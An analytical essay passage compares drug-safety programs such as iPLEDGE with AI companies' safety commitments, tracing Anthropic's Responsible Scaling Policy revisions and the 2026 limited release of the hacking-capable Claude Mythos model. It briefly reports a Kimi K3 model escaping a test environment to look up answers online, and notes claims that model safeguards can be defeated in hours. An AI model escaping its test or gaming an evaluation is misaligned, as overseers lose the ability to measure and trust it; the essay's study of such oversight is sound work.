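Shin and colleagues, in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, compared the two programs among 8,344 women in a Californian health system between 2004 and 2008. They confirmed each exposed pregnancy from medical charts. The rate of exposed pregnancies fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.69). There were only 29 such pregnancies, about 18 before the change and 11 after it, so the data are consistent with iPLEDGE halving the rate or having no effect.

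If a course lasts about five months, the later rate is about 6.4 pregnancies per 1,000 years of treatment. Mitchell had reported 7.7 under Roche's education program in the 1990s. The comparison is rough, because his figure came from women who had agreed to be surveyed and may have been more careful than most. Still, two rounds of tightening seem to have lowered the pregnancy rate surprisingly little.

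National figures improved after iPLEDGE began, but they are hard to interpret. Harvard Gazette (2019) reported that pregnancies, abortions and fetal defects all decreased, though none stopped. Reports to the FDA peaked at 768 pregnancies in 2006 and settled at 218 to 310 a year after 2011. These totals depend on how many women take the drug and how many pregnancies are reported, and iPLEDGE's monthly tests may have revealed more pregnancies in its first year. An editorial summarized in NHS's *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy* concluded that the figures could not show whether iPLEDGE worked, only that exposure continued at unacceptable levels. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports a yearly pregnancy rate of 0.65% in the first year and between 0.3% and 0.5% afterward.

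Almost no pregnancies were exposed to thalidomide under similar rules, but few thalidomide users could become pregnant, whereas many isotretinoin users are young women. A monthly test detects a pregnancy only after it has begun, and registering patients does not make them take a contraceptive pill. A restriction's record with one group of users is therefore weak evidence of how it will work with another.

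The FDA has since decided that the burden of some of the rules outweighed their benefit. A woman who missed the seven-day window for collecting her first prescription had to wait at least 19 days before her next test. In a document the FDA published, the program's operators defended this wait and counted 12 pregnancies detected during it since the program's twelfth year. In late 2023 the FDA nevertheless told manufacturers to drop the wait and to let doctors accept home pregnancy tests during treatment. Loosening a restriction isn't always a sign of weakness, since a rule that delays many patients to catch a few pregnancies may do more harm than good.

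### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic makes a similar argument about its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". If a model was about to reach the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause its training and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of the main changes up to February 2026, and the company recorded later ones on its website.

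| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Requires a general argument for safety instead of fixed tests; extends the testing interval from three months to six; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
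| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the thieves its ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds regular public Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, but the May 2025 change was awkwardly timed because it relaxed the ASL-3 standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. The change took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's reason, which may be true, was that few employees could steal a model and that outsiders were more likely to misuse one by getting around its safeguards.

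That month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that Anthropic was releasing an ASL-3 model without having defined ASL-4. An Anthropic employee replied that the company had published the ASL-4 capability thresholds and tested the model against them. Both were partly right, because the policy gave the thresholds but never clearly defined the safeguards required once a model reached them.

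The February 2026 version made the largest change. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

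Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models from state-backed hackers, which he thought impossible in the time available without a pause that might last years. He also expected that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm nobody. Anthropic had adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the danger was low, but nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still couldn't show that the danger was high. He expected the company to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a pause would look like a false alarm.

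One of his reasons is that the promise distorted the company's judgment. Finding a dangerous ability could force Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

The events of that month fit his account, but they also fit a less flattering one, in which Anthropic dropped a requirement because it was about to apply. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy removed the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for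 a rewrite for a year, and Anthropic published a report on the model's risks anyway, so the change was not simply a last-minute escape from the requirement. But an outsider can't tell how much the approaching threshold influenced the decision.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that the new policy made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a real pause would attract far more attention than a report admitting high risk while the company kept selling. They came to see the new policy more favorably because it kept the existing safeguards and because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

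The promise was never unconditional, as defenders point out, but the original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This meant that ordinary competition could have released Anthropic from its promise 16 months before the change that caused the outcry.

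On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This partial pause is the best evidence so far against the prediction that a careful lab will never slow down alone. But a company can stop releasing models while it continues to train them, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

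### The dispute over "second-best" models

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought it had made a different promise, to avoid pushing the frontier at all. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen understood from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own figures outperformed the best public models.

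An Anthropic employee replied that he had never had this impression, even before he joined, and had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models. Others thought Claude 3 had barely advanced the frontier, or attributed the confusion to honest miscommunication. The forum post acknowledges that Anthropic never made a hard public commitment, and mainly criticizes the company for not clearing up the confusion.

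All of this rests on recollections of private conversations. Two people separately came away with the same understanding, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but neither had anything in writing that he could hold the company to. Karnofsky assumed this kind of restraint in his 2023 case for a careful lab, so the case for a lab that regularly releases the most capable model must rest on a different argument.

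It also made the Responsible Scaling Policy more important. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post said that when he complained about the frontier promise, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was what really bound the company. He therefore regarded the 2026 rewrite as a broken promise, whatever exceptions the text contained. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

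### What happens when rivals are less careful

Other companies' policies also take careless competitors into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer February 2025 framework, the company's use of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which it would not do if a rival's model already made the same attack possible.

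These clauses rely on marginal risk, the extra danger that one company adds to the existing danger. This is the right measure for judging a single decision, and much of the case for cautious entry depends on it. But if every company accepts a little extra danger because the others are already dangerous, the total can become large. OpenAI's conditions limit this somewhat. Anthropic's policy requires its board and the Trust to approve any Risk Report in which an argument of this kind plays a major role.

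Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to delay its most capable models for stronger ones in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk.

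Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation the argument for a cautious entrant is about. A single secretive competitor could also keep the second promise from ever applying. Karnofsky describes the promises as a signal of the company's intentions and doesn't claim that they solve the problem. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it still listed as current in December (Anthropic 2026), Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

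Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. Promises like this could raise standards, but they cover only the cheap safeguards that firms would be most likely to copy anyway.

### Restrictions that keep out competitors

Celgene's system for thalidomide prevented birth defects and also gave the company control over who could get the drug. A company that wants to sell a generic copy has to test it against the original, so it needs samples. Celgene refused to sell them to the generic maker Mylan, citing safety. Mylan sued in 2014, saying the refusals had gone on for years even though the FDA had accepted Mylan's safety plan for the tests. Celgene denied breaking the law and settled in 2019 for $62 million.

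Other brand-name companies did the same, some with drugs that had no special safety program. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals raised the price of Daraprim, a drug for a parasitic infection, from $13.50 to $750 a pill, and tightly controlled distribution to keep samples from generic firms. A federal judge later banned Turing's founder, Martin Shkreli, from the drug industry for life.

In 2007, Congress barred companies from using safety programs to block generics, but generic firms had no effective way to enforce the ban until the CREATES Act of 2019. A generic firm can now sue for samples, and a court can add a penalty as large as the brand's revenue from the drug during the delay. If the drug has a restricted safety program, the FDA must first approve the generic firm's precautions. The act did not change the rules for patients, because a company can protect patients without also deciding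 which competitors may test its drug.

Critics suspect AI companies of a similar strategy. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt start-ups. Safety rules often have fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily, and rules against releasing model weights favor companies that sell access to closed models. Large AI companies also commonly forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones.

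Anthropic replied that it had supported California's SB 53, whose main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic also recommends in its policy that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary work. This answers the charge about start-ups well, but it answers the charge about open-weight models less well, since some of their makers are large enough that such rules would cover them.

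Amodei has also pointed to safety decisions that cost Anthropic money. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), these included holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. A restriction that loses sales is less likely to be a pretext, although some of those firms may have been competitors.

In June 2026 Anthropic changed course after a backlash over restrictions that silently downgraded its Fable 5 model. The company said the restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work" (Fortune, 2026). That suggests they did affect some machine-learning work, which is what a competitor would want the model for. Such a limit could be both a sensible precaution against uncontrolled AI research and commercially useful. But if a company applies it in secret, nobody outside can check which customers it affects.

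### What can hold a company to its word

Corporate structure has a poor record of keeping companies strict. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, can choose a majority of the company's board. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the Trust had no veto over the February 2026 rewrite. The Trust's newer powers over outside reviews are more promising, though it hasn't had them long.

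A contract is stronger, but only if the other party wants the company to keep the promise. Moskovitz invested based on an impression rather than a contractual commitment. Customers may want a restriction removed. In early 2026 the US Department of War demanded full access to Claude, and Anthropic refused, objecting to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune reported that the department then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which limited its use by military agencies and defense contractors. Anthropic kept its restriction despite this penalty and its customer's opposition.

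There is more evidence that reputation can get safety work started. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons without a public goal that staff would have been embarrassed to miss. The critic who commented on his post doubts that this achieved much, and estimates that about ten hours of effort will defeat the safeguards on any model, though he admits he has not studied the question for long. Anthropic later set a goal of finding weaknesses in these safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that, by its own assessment, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

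Reputation does less to stop a company from abandoning a promise. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Investors matter more to its survival, and they don't seem to share this disappointment or to mind caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped when it announced the November pause.

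Regulators who can stop sales have the best record of keeping a restriction in place. Celgene could not have dropped thalidomide's pregnancy tests without the FDA's permission, and isotretinoin's makers have run iPLEDGE for two decades. Regulators can't guarantee that a restriction works, as iPLEDGE shows. SB 53 gives California much less power over AI companies, because a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

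The best experimental evidence is for outside audits, though it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists found that these auditors reported only 7% of factories as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% broke it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution.

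Anthropic's arrangements fall between the two systems. It chooses its own reviewers, but the Trust must approve them, and they may not have a financial interest in the company. The policy requires an outside review only when the Trust requests one, or when a Risk Report covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its own procedures. Such a review would have found nothing wrong in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause, because the company changed the policy rather than breaching it.

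## What a limited release bought: Claude Mythos in 2026

Six weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can use, and at writing exploits, which are programs that attack through those flaws. From April 7, 2026, Anthropic supplied it only to organizations that would use it for defense, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a tool as strong.

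How much good the limited release did depends on how long the defenders were ahead and how much they repaired in that time. Both are easier to measure than the effects of the first Claude, because government institutes now test the leading models and Anthropic publishes a running count of repairs.

### The April release

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that more than 40 organizations would use Mythos Preview to check their own code and open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, joined a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

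Anthropic may have given up less than it seemed to by limiting the release. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to put this version of Claude Mythos on general sale. He expected other AI companies to have similarly powerful models in 6 to 18 months.

OpenAI was already finalizing a comparable model, which it planned to offer to a small set of companies through an existing program for trusted security users. It introduced its restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic's announcement. The two companies therefore seem to have reached much the same policy separately.

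Anthropic also briefed the US cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Department about the model. It had given no such warning in 2022, when it held back the first Claude. This time the government responded, but not in the way Anthropic would have chosen.

### Fable 5 and the June directive

On May 22, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. On June 9, it released one, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explained that Fable 5 was the same underlying system as Mythos 5, the new version for vetted users. In Fable, a filter passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had made the filter "deliberately more conservative" at first, so it would also catch some legitimate work.

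The May statement had promised a general release soon, so the safeguards were probably well advanced when Anthropic called them inadequate. The public waited only nine weeks for a version with safeguards. Amodei's figure of four months for holding Mythos back presumably includes Anthropic's private testing before April.

With Fable, Anthropic shifted from restricting who could use the model to restricting what it would do, and it has since gone further in that direction. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, lists a score of 29.2% for Mythos Preview on a test of complete simulated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on the same test with its safeguards off. The tasks may have changed, but Anthropic now appears to sell everyone a model with considerably more of this ability than the one it withheld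 in April. The public's protection therefore depends on how well the safeguards work.

Fable 5 was on sale for a few days before the US government intervened. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that a directive from President Trump barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both offline to comply. About two weeks later, on June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Fable also returned, and Anthropic has since released newer versions.

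On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, but only for about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company accepted the limit as a temporary step but objected to government approval becoming "the long-term default".

The directive seems to have worked against its own purpose. It took the guarded model off the market along with the unguarded one, and it cut off the defenders Anthropic had made Mythos for. Anthropic had by then extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, yet its notice about restoring access mentions only American ones. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, told reporters that he had reviewed the research on Fable and found no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, people who lost access to Fable could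 have switched to an equally capable product with weaker safeguards. There seem to be no figures on how many did.

Anthropic's own warning was part of the cause. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had earlier accused the company of using fear to get regulations, said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks is hostile to Anthropic, but ABC News also traced officials' growing concern to the Mythos announcement. One premise of the case for entry is that governments listen to a company in the market. They listened to Anthropic, and as a result it was the first company to lose its product.

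### How long the head start lasted

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one score and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If other companies had kept to the trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview around November.

OpenAI did better than the trend. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had run GPT-5.5 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3. But Epoch AI points out that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the Glasswing partners had a much stronger one. Epoch estimated that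 GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, which leaves the stronger Mythos with a lead of roughly four months. The margins of error overlap, so the true lead could have been shorter.

A rival like OpenAI can still monitor its customers and ban some of them, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model. The more important deadline for defenders is therefore when an open-weight model catches up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cybersecurity tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Counting from April 7, a lag of 4 to 7 months would end between early August and early November, although AISI cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos had made.

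Early tests suggested that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights that month. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious outcome the test measures, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack, K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models.

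K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-protected companies.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up. Moonshot launched it on October 23 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level and judged that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held.

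Moonshot had promised the weights by November 4, just under five months after Mythos 5 came out and about seven months after Mythos Preview. Epoch AI considered Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so seven months is a fair estimate of the head start defenders had before a comparable model was available without restrictions. That is near the short end of Graham's forecast.

How much of the seven months Anthropic can take credit for depends on the comparison. If it had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April without adequate safeguards, attackers could have used it at once, so withholding and then safeguarding it may have delayed them by the full seven months. If Anthropic had never built the model, attackers would probably have waited about as long for an open-weight equivalent. Defenders would have had OpenAI's models within weeks, though perhaps slightly worse ones, so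 on this comparison building Mythos would have gained them between a few weeks and a few months. The first comparison is the right one for judging the decision to withhold the model, while the second is closer to the question of whether a careful company should be at the frontier at all.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Fable. If he is right, the second comparison is worse for Anthropic, because its public release helped an open-weight rival. Moonshot can't have had long to copy Fable, since K3 came out 37 days after it and Fable was offline for at least two weeks of that time. The Decoder suggests that such copying could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Fable's filter would then have limited what a copier could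 learn from it, but by October Moonshot had evidently found other ways to improve.

### How many flaws anyone fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. These figures come from Anthropic, which did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

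Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities in the public records of 21 notable organizations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. It warned that a surge in spending on the search, rather than a better model, may explain some of the increase.

The open-source program is better documented. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws it reports to maintainers, the people responsible for each project. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2. The figures include flaws that other Claude models found.

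| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

As of November, the reported flaws had come from a pool of 37,966 candidates, most of which no person had checked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed that 94% of those were real.

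In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses the patch. Many were also overloaded already, and some asked the company to send its reports more slowly. The 90-day period no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, about 970 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later, minus any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates.

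Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 3 flaws a day, while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, they would need almost four years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. The real backlog is smaller, because Anthropic sent many of the reports without an outside check and some will turn out to be wrong or unimportant. But repair was clearly the limiting factor. A head start one month longer would have added only about 100 patches, so funding maintainers might have improved safety more than an even better model. Anthropic provided up to $100 million for use of the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

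Companies that fix their own code are much faster. In three weeks, business customers of a new tool called Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Glasswing has therefore probably helped its corporate partners much more than the dashboard shows, but much of the software that volunteers maintain remains exposed.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. Axios reported in June that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. An organization that takes weeks to install updates has little protection against attackers with a model like that, even if the software's maker did everything right.

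In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) audited the program after about five months. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. He could find only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's itemized ledger, although Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Similarly, Anthropic's own figures from May show that its reviewers had confirmed only 62% of the flaws Mythos rated as serious. Counts of serious flaws that rely on Claude's ratings are probably too high by a third or more.

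Garrity also thought the many withdrawn entries cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings were real. This point is weaker because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company withdraws entries for several reasons, including when an edit to the details creates a new entry for the same flaw.

These figures count flaws, but the limited release was meant to prevent attacks. Some of the flaws would never have interested an attacker, while a single one of the others might have led to a disaster. So the repairs are evidence that the head start was useful, but we can't calculate from them how much harm it prevented.

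### Whether cheaper models would have done

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the prominent security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust claims it would not document.

Epoch AI's analysis, which came out three days later, supports part of this. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, Mythos found only one real vulnerability, of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the AI tools he had used before.

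These examples don't show that the cheaper models were equally useful. Recognizing a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, and several AI scanners had already checked curl. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly far ahead at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Mythos may have helped defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered, which saves human effort, the resource in shortest supply.

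This division of skills helps Anthropic's case for withholding the model. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, which public models already did fairly well. Attackers also need working exploits, and Mythos had its clearest lead in producing them. A public release would therefore have added more to attackers' abilities than to defenders'. But the same division of skills also means defenders could have made many of the same repairs without Mythos, if somebody had paid for the search.

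### Moonshot's filter

If Anthropic's caution set a standard, Moonshot was the most surprising company to follow it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training material while keeping general programming. The company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

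This suits an open-weight model better than removable safeguards do. Users can't unlock a skill that the model never learned, though they may still be able to teach the model that skill.

The effect was modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
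|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Version of K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than K3, and the filtering removed less than 10 of those points, about a sixth. One likely reason is that general programming skill carries over to hacking. Another is that the new model is K3 with much more training on top, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so leaving data out of the later stage would not have erased what K3 had already learned.

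Moonshot may well have kept its promise, since by its own account K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models. But the promise was weak, because it allowed Moonshot to give everyone abilities that Anthropic still reserves for vetted users, as long as some closed model was better. AISI's tests suggest that Moonshot did so. DeepSeek's model was stronger than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, which would mean K3.1 Pro added less to the danger, but that is one company's measurement of its competitor.

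It is also unclear whether Moonshot was following Anthropic. A week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. A company that publishes its weights worldwide would have good reason to worry about such a rule. Moonshot was also under pressure from the US government, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up the answers online.

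The timing is evidence against the simplest version of the regulatory explanation. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before the draft appeared, and it had time to build an unfiltered version for comparison. But it may have known that rules were coming, or wanted to avoid giving either government a reason to act. Anthropic probably had an indirect influence, because the alarm over Mythos meant that every developer had to answer questions about hacking ability. There is little sign that competition for customers or staff, the usual mechanism of a race to the top, played any part. Users lost almost nothing from the filtering, though, because the model's general programming scores stayed close to those of Claude Opus 5.5, so a rival could filter its data the same way with little loss to its own users.

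### Who chose the defenders

Some objections would apply even if the head start had worked perfectly. Anthropic alone decided who got protection first, and most of the eleven named members of Glasswing were large American companies that could already afford good security. A regional hospital or a foreign water company had the same reason to fear the new models but had no access to Mythos.

The best defense of the choice is that billions of people use software from Apple, Google and Microsoft, so fixing one flaw there protects far more people than fixing one at a hospital. The Linux Foundation and the scans of open-source projects extended this protection to software that nobody sells. The hospital also benefits if it installs its updates, but it gets no help with custom software or with old equipment whose maker no longer issues patches.

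Selective access also concentrates power. An organization that can use Mythos to find flaws in its own systems could use it to find them in other people's. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which makes abuse riskier for a customer but requires even more trust in Anthropic. Wider access would have spread the power more evenly but also given it to criminals.

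In June the government took over some of the decisions about who got access, and it was not obviously fairer. It used nationality as a test and approved about 20 customers for OpenAI, which did not publish their names. It was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude at the time. A legislature could set public criteria and allow appeals, but none had done so by the time Mythos was ready.

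Another objection is that the announcement advertised what Mythos could do. As with DALL·E 2's waiting list, people heard a great deal about a product they could not have. The publicity helped Anthropic's reputation, and it showed criminals and foreign governments what to aim for. But OpenAI was already close to matching Mythos, and Axios reported that China had previously used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organizations, so the most dangerous attackers hardly needed the announcement. Network operators needed to know that they would soon have to install patches much faster, and Anthropic could not have told all of them in secret.

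Access has since become less exclusive. Security teams can apply through a verification program to use Mythos 5.2 or the hacking-related abilities of Anthropic's cheaper models, and life sciences researchers have a similar program. Anthropic still judges the applications, including any from its competitors.
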